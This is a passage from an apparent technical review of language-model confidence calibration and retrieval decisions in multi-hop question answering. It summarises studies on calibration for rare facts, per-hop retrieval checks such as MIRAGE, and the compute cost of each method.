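| The probability of "true" when asked if its answer is true | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| A trained predictor of whether the model knows the answer | 0.08 | 0.82 |

A model's stated confidence is poor on both measures. The probability it assigns to the answer's words ranks answers well but needs rescaling before a system can use it in the formula. Even a decent ranking may help little in practice. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues asked Llama whether each draft was true and revised the ones it rated as doubtful. This meant revising 85% to 93% of the drafts, and it scored less than a tenth of a point higher than revising all of them.

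A model's confidence is least reliable on rare facts, where a system most needs it. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were wrong more often and worse calibrated on rare facts than on common ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that confidence does not fall in proportion as knowledge becomes less popular. In a product recommendation test, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that Claude named real catalogue items 40% of the time, instead of 50%, for users whose target item was obscure, but its confidence was essentially unchanged.

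A popular name can itself raise confidence. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence on multiple-choice questions stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models picked obscure or popular options, even though accuracy was 45% for the obscure picks and 3% for the popular ones. Popular options were evidently almost always wrong in this test, so 3% is not the accuracy to expect elsewhere.

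*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on very rare diseases. A 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. The score for how well its word probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones fell from 0.79 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong answers on the rarest diseases therefore tended to get higher probabilities than right ones, and a system that kept only the likeliest answers would have kept the worse ones. The model's stated confidence still ranked those answers well, at 0.905, while models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were close to chance.

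These models got at most 5% of the rarest cases right, so even with perfect ranking, a system that must get half its answers right could answer no more than 10% of those cases from memory. Among the tenth of cases each was most confident about, systems that searched first got 74% to 83% right, while the models alone got 2% to 18% right.

### Choosing at each hop

A model may recall one fact in a multi-hop question reliably and the next poorly. Suppose it recalls the bridge entity correctly 95% of the time and the final fact 50% of the time, while the retrieved text is right 80% of the time for each. Using memory for both facts gives 47.5% accuracy, and using the text for both gives 64%. Using memory for the bridge entity and the text for the final fact gives 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. To choose a source for each fact this way, a system needs a separate confidence estimate for each, because a single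 estimate for the whole answer doesn't show which fact the model recalls poorly.

A model can also become confident in a whole answer before it has complete evidence. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that partial evidence can make confident wrong answers to multi-hop questions more common. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises that line of work as showing that one confirmed intermediate fact can have this effect, which complete evidence then reverses. In its own conversations, *Not One Belief* found that evidence repaired a persistent error only when the evidence contained the answer.

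The same pattern appears when search systems decide to stop searching. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* counted a run as overconfident if the model answered in fewer steps than the question had hops, without sufficient evidence. Overconfidence grew with the number of hops in DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast, and was worst in GPT-5. It stayed low in Claude Sonnet 4.5 regardless of the number of hops. All of these models now have successors.

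Checking each hop can fix part of the problem. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) trained a small classifier to predict, for each sub-question, whether the passages found so far contained the needed fact. On MuSiQue, it flagged half of the hops as missing the fact. Accuracy fell from 68.7% for questions with no flagged hops to 8.5% for those with four.

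Mo and colleagues then searched again only at the flagged hops. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.6%, compared with 54.6% when they searched again at every hop, which took twice as many extra searches. With a stronger search method that fetched 20 candidates and reranked them, searching only at flagged hops scored 60.3% and searching at every hop scored 60.9%. At 47% of the hops where the fact was missing, further searching could not help because the passage marked as relevant had already been retrieved but did not state the fact. The classifier assesses only the passages, so it may also trigger searches for facts the model can already recall.

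*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence at each hop instead. It retrieves text, answers the sub-question and checks that the answer fits the text. If the answer does not fit, the model estimates how likely it is to be true. The system keeps the answer if the estimate is at least 50%, and otherwise answers again from the text. With GPT-4o, it scored 73.65% on a test of updated and invented facts, compared with 52.15% for the best earlier method.

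The confidence signal was near 0 for invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and near 1 for real facts that the supplied text contradicted, so it separated the two almost perfectly. The signal shows whether the model has a belief, but not whether that belief is still true. Xu and colleagues describe the contradicted memories as outdated, yet their rule keeps them. It would also keep the answer of a model that is sure Argentina holds the World Cup, even if the supplied text named a newer champion.

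### What each method costs

The table counts the work beyond a single answer. The figures for *MIRAGE* follow from the steps of its algorithm.

| Method | Extra work per question |
|---|---|
| Popularity threshold | None, and it saves the search on popular subjects |
| Asking the model if its draft is true | One short run, which produces a single word |
| Contrastive decoding, with or without routing | A second pass through the model for every word |
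| Return or revise | A draft, one run of the trained chooser and a revision for 36% to 60% of questions |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | About 12 requests to the model, one of which produces five versions of the notes |
| Mo and colleagues' check | A small classifier at each hop and about 1.3 more searches, against 2.65 when searching again at every hop |
| *MIRAGE* | Two to four runs per hop, plus one to split up the question |

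On the same hardware, Pham Van and Tran's system took 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen, while ordinary reading took 0.07 seconds. Leaving out the five extra versions of the notes cut the time to 3.7 seconds and lowered the score from 45.3 to 41.6, which was still well above the best competitor. Letting the model reason at length while writing its notes used about 15 times as many tokens and did not improve the score.

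Contrastive decoding needs fewer runs, but it requires the probabilities of every possible next word. Open-weight models provide these, but Jiang and colleagues note that their method does not work with services that return only text. The trained choosers need graded answers, which someone has to collect before the system can start. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that asking a model about its confidence avoids training but still takes additional runs.
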